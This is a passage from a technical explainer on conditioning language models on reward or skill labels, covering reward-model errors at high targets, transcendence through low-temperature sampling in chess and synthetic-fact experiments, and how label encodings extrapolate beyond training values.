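Relabeling doesn't remove the reward model's own errors. The reward model gives a response the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't average out the errors. Because these errors aren't due to luck, a conditioned model can reliably produce responses that are worse than their scores suggest.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two common ones, each with probability 0.49, have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A rare one, with probability 0.02, has a true acceptability of 0.4 but gets the highest reward because of a spurious feature. Without a reward label, the average acceptability is 0.74. Conditioning on exactly the highest reward always returns the rare response, so acceptability falls to 0.4. If the model is instead conditioned on a top bin that holds the two responses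 with the highest rewards, the rare one makes up only 4% of the bin, and the average acceptability is 0.88.

Luck in Paster and colleagues' original sense also matters in tasks with several turns, and they list conversation among the random environments. Suppose customers rate a support assistant at the end of each chat. A quick guess that happens to fit the customer's problem may earn a better rating than careful questions, so lucky guesses will be overrepresented among the top-rated chats. A model trained to imitate those chats will also guess, but its guesses will often not fit new customers' problems.

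### When a cutoff helps and when it hurts

These examples might suggest that developers should avoid high cutoffs, but a cutoff can also make conditioning more effective. Russo compared conditioning on a cutoff with the cautious alternative from the previous section, which counts a response as a success with probability equal to its rescaled score. Let $A$ be an action's true advantage and $\tilde A$ its advantage at passing the cutoff. Let $\mathcal I$ and $\tilde{\mathcal I}$ be the action-influence under the cautious criterion and the cutoff. Then at any state,

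$$\frac{\text{true gain from the cutoff}}{\text{true gain from the cautious criterion}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}}{\mathcal I}}\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}(A,\tilde A).$$

The square root measures how much more sharply the cutoff separates the actions. The correlation measures alignment, or how well passing the cutoff tracks real value. If the cutoff separates actions three times as sharply, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.5 times the gain, while a correlation of 0.2 gives only 0.6 times the gain. A negative correlation makes the policy worse than before.

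In the two-type example, the correlation can only be 1 or −1 because there are only two types to compare. It switches to −1 at a cutoff of about 7.67, above which erratic responses pass more often than steady ones.

Russo's example is a slot machine with 100 arms. One arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts stay close to that value. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average but usually give something near 0 or near 1. The old policy pulls arms at random and averages 0.504. The cautious criterion raises the average to about 0.507.

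A cutoff of 0.8 raises the average to about 0.512, because the special arm passes 92% of the time and the others about 30% of the time. The gain peaks at a cutoff of about 0.83, then shrinks and becomes a loss near 0.97. At 0.99, the volatile arms pass more often than the special one, and the average falls to about 0.501. The loss is tiny because no arm averages less than 0.5. But the new policy has almost stopped using the best arm, so further rounds of conditioning would start from a worse position.

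### How accurate reward models are at the top

Whether a high target is safe for text depends on how many of the highest-scoring responses deserve their scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models based on rubrics (lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks) by comparing their scores with GPT-4.1's direct judgments on 1,000 prompts. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of response pairs from a weaker model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. Refining the rubrics on pairs of very good responses raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%.

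These figures make the problem look worse than it is for conditioning. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, but two strong responses often satisfy the same criteria, and a tie does no harm if both belong in the top bin. They also compared responses from two models, rather than high-scoring and low-scoring responses from one model. The results still suggest that reward models have trouble telling excellent responses from good ones, so a label for the very best responses may carry little information.

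Zhang and colleagues also proved that errors among the best responses do the most damage in reinforcement learning, because the optimizer gives exponentially more weight to higher scores. This result only partly applies to conditioning. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 10%. A label for the top tenth still selects exactly the right responses, whose average quality is at the 95th percentile. A target at the very top of the scale selects responses at the 90th percentile. This loss in quality is less serious than selecting a poor response with a top score, as in the three-response example.

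*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that in policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless or even help training. Ranking accuracy counts them all as equally harmful. Accuracy measures that accounted for these differences usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though the correlation could still be weak. A reward model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe a high target is.

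### How far the evidence from reward optimization applies

Most evidence that high scores can be misleading comes from optimizing a model directly against a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the model's responses then drift away from those the reward model was trained on, making the reward model's scores less accurate. Exact conditioning avoids this problem.

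Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the drop in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They split the responses generated during training by whether the reward model's training data supported every token. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. Under the Gaussian model, $\lambda$ would fall from about 0.53 to 0.06, so almost all of an unsupported response's apparent advantage would be error.

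Exact conditioning never produces a response outside the behavior distribution, but the reward model may be unreliable even on the data it labels. SteerLM, for example, uses its attribute prediction model to label responses that nobody rated, and these may differ from the responses that model was trained on. Repeated rounds of sampling and relabeling, as in Quark, also let the responses drift away from the original data.

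Best-of-$n$ sampling, where a developer draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, is a closer comparison because, like conditioning, it only selects among responses that the original model already gives. Gao and colleagues still needed a term for declining quality to fit their best-of-$n$ results, as they did for their reinforcement learning results. They attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Selection can favor such responses without any drift in the model, because a response that appears once in thousands of samples is probably rare in that data too.

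Aouad and colleagues give a limit that applies to conditioning directly. They assume that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that a policy's only information about it comes from $M$ comparisons. Whatever method the policy uses, its average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the original model and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Conditioning on the top fraction $c$ of responses has $K=\log(1/c)$, which is 1.6 for the top fifth and 13.8 for the top millionth. With 300,000 comparisons, the other term is at most 13.3. A one-in-a-million target therefore asks for more selection than even that much data can support, while a top fifth is nowhere near the limit.

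A wide bin also limits the damage from any single flaw in the reward model. Conditioning on the top fraction $c$ can multiply a response's probability by at most $1/c$. If one response in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, a top-fifth label raises that share to at most five in 10,000. An optimizer with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model could learn to produce such responses almost every time. If only these responses reach the target, $c$ is tiny and the limit no longer protects against them.

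As a direct test, Gao and colleagues suggested requesting a range of proxy scores from a Decision Transformer and measuring the gold score it achieves at each. Published results of this test on text are hard to find, so nobody can yet say at what target a conditioned language model's response quality typically peaks.

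## How a model can outperform the people or models it imitates

A model can outperform everyone who contributed to its training data, even though exact conditioning can't give a better response than the best one in the data. A weak chess player makes many good moves along with the bad ones. A model that copied only the good moves would beat that player using moves the player also makes.

### Why plain imitation falls short and low temperature helps

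Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this idea a formal definition. Suppose $k$ experts, who may be people or models and needn't be good, all answer prompts from the same distribution. Expert $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$, and each training example comes from an expert picked at random. The training data then follow the mixture

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x).$$

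Let $R(f)$ be the average reward of a policy $f$ on the test prompts. A model $\hat f$ trained on this data achieves *transcendence* if

$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i).$$

The model only has to beat the best expert's average, which is easier than beating the best response in the data.

With unlimited data, $\hat f$ equals $\bar f$. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. A model that samples from the learned mixture unchanged therefore never achieves transcendence in this setting.

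Lowering the sampling temperature $\tau$ can change the result. Temperature usually replaces each probability $p(y)$ with one proportional to $p(y)^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$ the probabilities stay the same, and in the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable response. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. They proved that the model achieves transcendence at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the mixture's most probable responses have a higher average reward than the best expert's responses.

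Suppose two experts each give the right response 40% of the time and make one particular mistake the other 60%, with a different mistake for each expert. A model that imitates both equally gives the right response 40% of the time and each mistake 30% of the time, so at a low enough temperature it is almost always right. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help a model of only one expert, because each expert's most common response is wrong. Low temperature works here like a majority vote, so if both experts made the same mistake, the model would almost always make it too.

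Two further proofs show that low temperature also achieves transcendence in more general cases. One covers a single expert who gives the best response except for occasional random errors. The other covers specialists who each answer one kind of prompt perfectly and guess at random on the rest, as long as the test includes at least two of those kinds.

### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess server. The games were plain text, and the models never saw a board or the rules. Each training set included only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels.

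The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity in the training data. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, so a vote among many such players would remove the errors. A 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way, perhaps because stronger players' remaining mistakes are more alike. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. This fits the explanation, but three training sets are too few to establish it.

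The gain came mostly from a small share of positions. In 100 games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues say their results show errors being removed and give no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

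Maia's developers trained nine chess models to imitate human players, each on games from one skill level, and every model played above the level of its training data. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares the weakest model to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes.

None of these models had a score label. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained only on the moves and the result, which came at the end of the text, too late to influence the moves. Low temperature is therefore a separate way to outperform the contributors, and evidence for it doesn't show that a high target score would do the same.

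### Combining low temperature with a score label

A developer can also request a high score and sample at a low temperature. This would solve the problem in Russo's two-armed bandit, where conditioning on success chose the better arm only 50.5% of the time. That arm is still the more probable choice, so at a low temperature the agent would always pull it and get all of the available gain instead of 1% of it.

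But the vote can also favor a bad response if it is common enough. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' noisy raters approve a good response 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If only 5% of the responses are good, bad responses make up 68% of the approved ones. At low temperature, a model conditioned on approval would then always give the bad response and get approval 10% of the time. A model neither conditioned on approval nor sampled at low temperature would get approval 14% of the time.

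Long text adds another difficulty because a language model applies the temperature to each token separately. People who agree on an answer may word it in many ways, so a low temperature may favor the most common wording rather than the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on reading questions with short answers, where differences in wording matter less. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the answers, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show that the models outperformed those people.

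### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform every source it imitates. *Skill denoising* is the majority vote described above. *Skill selection* means following whichever expert knows the topic. *Skill generalization* means combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

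To test these separately, the researchers built a network of about 54,500 facts about invented people, places and things. They fine-tuned language models on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, who each knew part of the network. Because the facts were fictional, the models couldn't have learned them before fine-tuning.

In the denoising test, each expert replaced a random share of the facts with false ones. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. This answer was usually right because, for a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the true answer while the other 80 gave many different false ones. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

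Selection requires experts to write more often about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_x$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, and let $g(a\mid x)$ be the probability that a training example with prompt $x$ came from $a$. If the model samples from the mixture unchanged, it can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0.$$

Whoever is better on a prompt should tend to supply more of the examples for it. In the experiment, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together train a nearly perfect model if there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own topics. Their errors still seem to have been random rather than shared misconceptions, so voting may have helped here too.

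Generalization was much harder. The model had to combine two facts, such as who wrote a film and which award that writer won, when no single expert knew both. It trained on 80,000 chained questions that a single expert could answer, then correctly answered 34% of those that needed two experts. Guessing the most common answer of the right type got 20%. More varied wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate fact first raised it above 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into selection, because each step then needs only one expert's knowledge.

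They argue that chaining is simpler than memorizing because the model has to store only the single facts and a fixed mechanism for combining them, rather than every chained answer. If training favors simpler solutions, the model should start to chain once the chained examples sufficiently outnumber the single facts. The experiment had 80,000 chained examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the 34% result suggests that real training follows this theoretical argument only loosely.

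A high score label is most likely to trigger selection. With exact conditioning on score $r$, the weight on expert $i$ becomes

$$g(i\mid x,r)\propto g(i\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,i),$$

where $p(r\mid x,i)$ is how often that expert scores $r$ on this prompt. The label therefore gives more weight to whoever does well on the prompt, even if all the experts write about everything equally often.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor answer equal numbers of legal and medical questions. Raters approve each expert's answers 90% of the time within their field and 30% of the time outside it, so both experts average 60%, as does a model that imitates them without a label. When conditioned on approval, the model imitates the lawyer on 75% of legal questions and the doctor on 75% of medical ones. This raises its approval rate to 75%, higher than either expert's, even without a low sampling temperature. In the earlier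 example of two models with approval rates of 80% and 40%, one contributor was better on every prompt, so conditioning couldn't raise the imitating model's approval rate to that contributor's level.

Denoising works without a label, and a very high target might even weaken it. If the responses in the top bin come from a few similar contributors, a vote among them can remove less error, as in the chess data capped at a rating of 1500. A label could help generalization only if the model has learned a meaning for high scores that also applies to prompts for which it never saw a high score.

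### Transfer from other prompts

In the earlier example, the best training response to prompt A scored 3, and the best response to prompt B scored 4. What the model learned from B about responses that score 4 can affect its response to A because the same parameters process both prompts.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose the network learned

$$\log p(y\mid x,v)=a(x,y)+b(v,y)+c(x,v),$$

where $a$ measures how well response $y$ fits prompt $x$, $b$ is the effect of label $v$ on the response, and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because $b$ doesn't depend on the prompt, it transfers completely. If responses to B that scored 4 included a worked example and those that scored 2 didn't, the label 4 will also make a worked example more likely on A. The result may be better than any recorded response to A. If A is a yes-or-no question, though, the worked example may just be padding.

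Real networks can also learn label effects that depend on the prompt, and developers can't tell from the training loss which effects will carry over. Li and colleagues argue that threshold labels written in words help, because the model sees the same kind of instruction at several levels and has already learned what "greater than" means. On a benchmark of programming problems, their model's efficiency score was 0.650 with one token per bin and 0.714 with worded thresholds. On the hardest problems, the score rose from 0.448 to 0.545.

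Transfer could explain the gain, but part of it could also come from training more on good responses. Li and colleagues keep only thresholds above the median, and with five equal bins only two qualify. By their formula, responses in the top bin then appear twice in the training data, those in the next bin once, and the rest not at all. The comparison is also between training methods, so it doesn't show whether the model beat the best recorded solution to any problem.

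*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides cleaner evidence that a model can learn what a label means and apply it to new cases. The researchers fine-tuned a model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people. One random string marked statements that agreed with the rest of the data, and another marked statements that contradicted it. In a second round of training, with new aliases and new people, the model relied more on statements marked with the first string than on those marked with the second.

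The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one type of question, the model did better with statements marked by a completely new string than with those marked as reliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. Their labels also changed what the model learned from later training, whereas a target score has to change what the model writes immediately.

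Evidence from ordinary text is mixed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of documents during pretraining and reported that prompting the finished models with suitable source labels improved their performance on other tasks. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) could not reproduce that method's results. It found that web addresses improved performance when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it had no examples. Models trained with quality scores added to the addresses performed worse than models with ordinary pretraining.

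### What a skill label changes inside a chess model

Transfer would be easier to understand if developers knew what a label does inside the network. A low label might make the model lose information it needs, or it might leave that information intact and change how the model uses it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests these possibilities in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves given the players' ratings. Maia-2 uses the same weights for all 11 of its skill labels, which range from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

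They selected 1.15 million positions where the model blunders under the lowest label but finds the best move under higher ones. They also wrote exact rules for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat or a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. For each concept, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier meant to detect the concept from the network's internal activity.

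The probes were about 96% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy hardly varied between skill labels. Probes trained with the highest label were still about 93% accurate when tested with the lowest. So the network still represents the threatened piece when it is given a beginner's label, even though it often plays a move that doesn't address the threat.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. In another test, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table gives the share of test positions in which the model chose the best move.

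| Skill label | Original model | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised accuracy in the lowest band to only 16.3%. An output layer trained solely on activity under the highest label reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the recovery didn't depend on training on low-label examples.

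These results suggest that the label mostly changes how Maia-2 uses its knowledge and has little effect on how much knowledge it contains. If language models work similarly, a high score label could bring out abilities the model has but doesn't show by default. This would also help explain why low-scoring training data can be useful. The model could learn facts from a poor response and use them better under a high label.

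The 82.8% probably overstates how close the low-label model was to playing well. Each new output layer was trained only on positions where one known concept mattered, so the researchers had in effect chosen the relevant concept for it. Layers trained for one concept did worse than the original model on positions that involved other concepts, except in the lowest band. The probes also cover only facts about the current board, so a low label might still reduce the model's ability to plan several moves ahead.

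In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) gives further evidence that a label can change how a fixed network computes. The experiments used Maia-3, which represents a rating as a point between a learned "weak" vector and a learned "strong" one, the method described in *Chessformer* (2026). Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads (the components that pass information between squares) in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a move. With the rating input at 2500, the heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network than with the input at 700.

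One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential at higher ratings. The heads behind the model's preferred blunders also shifted deeper, so deeper computation doesn't by itself indicate better play. For knight forks, the shift slowed from 0.169 layers between ratings of 700 and 800 to 0.013 layers between 2400 and 2500.

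Neither study shows that a label can make a model play better than its top label does. Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where Maia-2 already found the best move under its top label, and they used those moves as the targets for retraining. The top label therefore scored 100% by construction. The retrained layers brought weak play closer to the model's own best play, but testing whether they can improve on that best play would require positions where the top label fails.

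## How the form of the label decides what an unseen value means

A network first converts a label into a vector, a list of numbers. If a value occurs often in training, the network can learn what goes with its vector, whatever that vector is. For a value absent from training, the form of the label determines whether the vector is related to those the network learned from or is arbitrary.

As in the first section's example, suppose the training labels include helpfulness scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4, and a user requests a 3 or a 6. The table compares five forms of label.

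| Form of the label | Input for a 3 | Input for a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learned vector for each value | An untrained vector | An untrained vector, or none |
| Sinusoidal code | A new code, similar to its neighbors' | A new code that partly resembles lower values |
| Raw number | 3, between trained inputs | 6, further along the same line |
| Point on a line through two learned vectors, at 0 and 4 | 0.25 × low + 0.75 × high | 1.5 × high − 0.5 × low |
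| Digits in text | A familiar token in a new place | A familiar token in a new place |

### Separate vectors

Quark's reward tokens and the five bin tokens of Li and colleagues each have their own vector, which starts with random values. The model learns nothing about a token that isn't in the training examples, so training on examples labeled 4 doesn't change the vector for a 6. Many systems have no separate vector for a value outside the training range. Maia-2's top skill label covers every rating from 2000 up, so requests for 2100 and 3500 give the model the same input.

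*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers that learn a separate vector for each position in a text. The vectors for positions beyond the longest training text never enter the training loss, so they end up either at zero or at values unrelated to the task. In a long enough text, the score that should direct attention to the right token then contains no learned information about position.

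Researchers can expose a model to high position numbers by assigning the numbers at random during training. That fix doesn't work for score labels, because a training response labeled 6 would have to deserve a 6.

### Sinusoidal codes

A sinusoidal code turns a value $v$ into pairs of waves,

$$\sin\left(\frac{v}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\quad \cos\left(\frac{v}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad i=0,1,2,\ldots,$$

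where $d$ is the length of the vector. Every value has a code, whether or not it occurred in training. But the fastest pair repeats about every 6.28 units. For a value of 6 it is (−0.28, 0.96), which is much closer to the pair for 0, (0, 1), than to the pair for 4, (−0.76, −0.65). The slower pairs still place 6 beyond 4, so the model's response depends on which pairs it learned to use.

A model given a code for length can produce a length missing from its training data if nearby lengths are present. In *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length*, Takase and Okazaki (2019) trained a transformer to write headlines, with a code for the number of characters remaining. They then removed every headline of exactly the target length from the training data and trained again. For English headlines of 30, 50 and 75 characters, the average squared error in length stayed below 0.02. The training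 data still included headlines one character shorter or longer, so the model never had to go beyond its training range.

In *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of countdown on much longer targets. They fine-tuned BART, an older model with about 400 million parameters, to summarize news articles. Long summaries were rare in its training data. The model missed the requested length by an average of 2.6 tokens when they requested 200 to 224 tokens, and by 329 when they requested 925 to 949.

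The alternative gives the network a wave code for the fraction of the target length already written. This fraction runs from 0 to 1 for every target, so even a very long request gives the network inputs within its training range. With this code, the average errors for the same two groups of targets were 0.5 and 9.5 tokens. The errors still grew with length, perhaps because the model was trained on few long summaries.

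### Raw numbers

If the label is a raw number $v$, the first layer computes $wv+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors. Raising $v$ from 4 to 6 therefore changes this layer's output by the same vector as raising it from 2 to 4. But the later layers aren't linear, so the model's response need not continue the trend.

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, compared the two previous forms with raw numbers and with vectors filled with copies of the raw number. They trained small language models on sentences of up to 20 words, then requested sentences of 21 to 30 words. Some models were transformers and others were recurrent networks, an older design that carries a memory forward from word to word. The table shows how often each model hit the exact length.

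| Form of the label | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learned vectors | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Sinusoidal code | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| Raw number | 93.3% | 62.2% |
| Raw number repeated as a vector | 100.0% | 7.8% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/90, so each may be based on as few as 90 sentences. The gap between 93.3% and 10.0% is far too large to be chance, but small differences in the table mean little.

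The models also received the current length at every step, in the same form as the target. With raw numbers, a network could learn to stop when the two inputs match, and that rule works as well at 27 words as at 17. With a separate vector for each length, it would have to learn each match individually. This probably explains much of the raw number's advantage, though Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't test it by withholding the current length.

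They thought repeating the number might help, because each copy starts with different random weights and gives training another chance to find a good solution. This helped the recurrent network, but the transformer with repeated numbers typically missed by about six words.

The transformer also fell below 62.2% on another task. When the models had to paraphrase a question in 21 to 30 words, the recurrent network with a raw number hit the exact length 94.9% of the time and the transformer 1.1%. Both did poorly below the training range. After training on sentences of 7 to 30 words, the recurrent network with a raw number hit shorter targets 15.0% of the time, and the transformer never did.

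In a further test, the label stated how much a paraphrase should differ from the original, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the models on values up to 7, then requested higher ones. The recurrent network's average squared error was 7.1 when the label was a raw number and 23.6 when each value had a separate vector. The transformer's errors were nearly the same, at 21.7 and 21.4. Raw numbers therefore extrapolated fairly reliably to higher values in recurrent networks, but not in transformers.

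### Why length is easier than quality

The results for sentiment were weaker. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models on Yelp reviews labeled with 2 to 5 stars, then requested 1-star reviews. A classifier assigned the requested rating to 20% of the recurrent network's reviews when the label was a raw number, 35% when the number was repeated and 37% when it was encoded sinusoidally. When the models were trained on 1 to 3 stars and asked for 4 or 5, no form of label did better than 20%. Some of these failures may be classifier errors, since the classifier was right only about 65% of the time. Even for ratings that the models had trained on, the success rate never exceeded 54%.

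Separate vectors did worst on the 1-star request, where the recurrent network succeeded 1% of the time. Its average squared error was 15.7 out of a possible 16, so the classifier must have rated nearly every review at 5 stars. An untrained label can therefore push the model to the opposite extreme instead of having a neutral effect.

Length is easier because a program can count the words as the text grows, and the model can end the text at any step. A 27-word sentence also needs much the same vocabulary and grammar as a 17-word one.

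Botcazou and colleagues' progress fraction has no obvious equivalent for helpfulness. A reward model usually scores the finished response, and it is unclear what it would mean for half a response to have delivered half its helpfulness.

A higher score may also require content that the training responses lacked. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick expected this to be the main difficulty with sentiment, because extreme reviews contain words and phrases that milder ones don't. Fine-tuning only on lukewarm reviews gives a model few examples of enthusiastic language, and a better form of label can't make up for that. Large pretrained models may do better than these small models did, because their pretraining data includes enthusiastic reviews.

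### Points on a line, and chess ratings

Instead of feeding in the number itself, a developer can learn one vector for each end of a scale and mix the two. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionSmiths*, did this for image captions, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. They rescaled each caption's length to a number $v$ between 0 and 1 and gave the model the vector

$$E(v)=vE_1+(1-v)E_0=E_0+v(E_1-E_0).$$

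As they point out, this is the same as passing a raw number through one linear layer, with $w=E_1-E_0$ and $b=E_0$.

Almost every caption helps to train both end vectors, whereas a separate token is trained only on captions in its own group. On one dataset, captions generated with the end vectors missed their target length by 1.6 tokens on average. With separate tokens for 5 groups of captions the error was 13.8, and with 100 groups it was 9.7. More groups made the labels more precise, but each token had fewer examples, and the captions matched the human-written ones less well.

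Allie, a chess model, represents players' ratings in this way. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million online games. They decided against a separate token for each rating because there were too few games at each exact rating. Separate tokens would also hide the fact that a gap of 5 points is small and a gap of 500 is large. For a player rated $k$, Allie receives

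$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

The weak vector stands for a rating of 500 and the strong one for 3000, roughly the range of human players. Maia-3 uses the same method but places its vectors at 0 and 5000, so $\gamma=(5000-k)/5000$.

Both models can therefore take a rating that no human holds. For a request of 3500, Maia-3 receives 0.3 times its weak vector plus 0.7 times its strong one, and Allie receives 1.2 times its strong vector minus 0.2 times its weak one. This rating is beyond the human games in both cases, even though Maia-3 interpolates between its two vectors and Allie extrapolates. In training, Maia-3 never received its strong vector on its own, only mixtures that correspond to human ratings. Moving the end points further apart changes the coefficients but adds no information about stronger play. *Chessformer* notes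 that a raw rating would give the network the same capacity.

Neither paper reports a test with a rating above those in training. *Chessformer* used players' real ratings, up to about 2950, to test how well Maia-3 predicts human moves. Maia-3's accuracy dropped for ratings above 2600, and the paper leaves open whether the best possible accuracy also drops there. Litman went no higher than 2500. The shift toward deeper heads slowed as the rating rose, so equal steps along the input line don't produce equal changes in the network.

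Allie's results inside its training range give some reason to doubt that a higher label would help much. Zhang and colleagues had it play thousands of online games with its label set to its opponent's rating. It performed at 1134 against players rated 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. When they fixed the label at 2500 and had it always choose the most probable move, its performance rose to 2260.

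The model matched these opponents, with a performance of 2528, only when the researchers added a search through possible continuations. Without the search, a label of 2500 did not produce play at that level, even though the model had trained on games by such players. A label of 3500 might produce stronger play than a label of 2500, but it seems unlikely to produce play anywhere near 3500.

### Numbers written in text

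SteerLM writes its scores as digits, so a request for helpfulness 6 uses a token that was common in pretraining. The model probably learned then that 6 is more than 4. But fine-tuning included no responses labeled helpfulness 6, so the model may or may not apply what it learned about numbers to that score.

When a label states a length, models do seem to apply its meaning to unseen values. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, on prompts that stated the number of words in the response. One dataset contained one-sentence news summaries, which averaged 21 words in the test set and never exceeded 39. Asked for 50 words, the model missed the target by an average of 1.8 words. The average error was 3.4 words at a target of 80 and 10.4 at 130. On a dataset of conversations about bookings, where the longest test response had 54 words, the average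 error at a target of 130 was 23.9 words.

These errors are modest for targets two to three times as long as anything in the test sets. But 130 words was unusual only compared with the fine-tuning data. Phi-2's pretraining data included many longer passages, so the result doesn't show that the model could write a kind of text absent from all its training data.

Song and colleagues then trained the model to write a hidden marker every 20 words with the number of words remaining. At a target of 130 words, the average error fell from 10.4 to 1.0 on the summaries and from 23.9 to 7.5 on the conversations. This suggests that the model could interpret the target well enough but didn't accurately track how much it had written.

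Studies of larger models support this. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of length instructions, found that large language models generally followed them unreliably, especially when asked for long texts. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures to models misjudging how much they had written. Telling the models their current length during generation made them much more precise, without further training.

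A prompt alone can be enough to make a model write to an exact length. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that its method hit the exact length about 99% of the time, including for passages of several hundred tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes the method as a countdown prompt. Current models can therefore follow numeric length targets very closely if they have some way to keep count.

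This success may not extend to attributes that can't be counted. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) tests two ways to control writing style on a 7-point scale. The first puts an instruction such as "formality: 2/7" in the prompt, and the second turns the same number into a coefficient that strengthens or weakens the attribute during generation. Another language model then rates the text on the same scale.

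That design can show whether a request for 6 gives more formal text than a request for 5, but not what a request for 9 would do, because the judge has no rating above 7. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead measures intensity with Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, so they could register text more formal than anything the scale's top label produces.

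## What happens when the target exceeds every training reward

Li and colleagues gave a conditioned language model targets higher than any of its training labels. Slightly higher targets improved its responses a little, and much higher ones made them worse. However, a target can be higher than every label and still be lower than many of the scores used to make those labels.

### Why a top-bin label leads to average results

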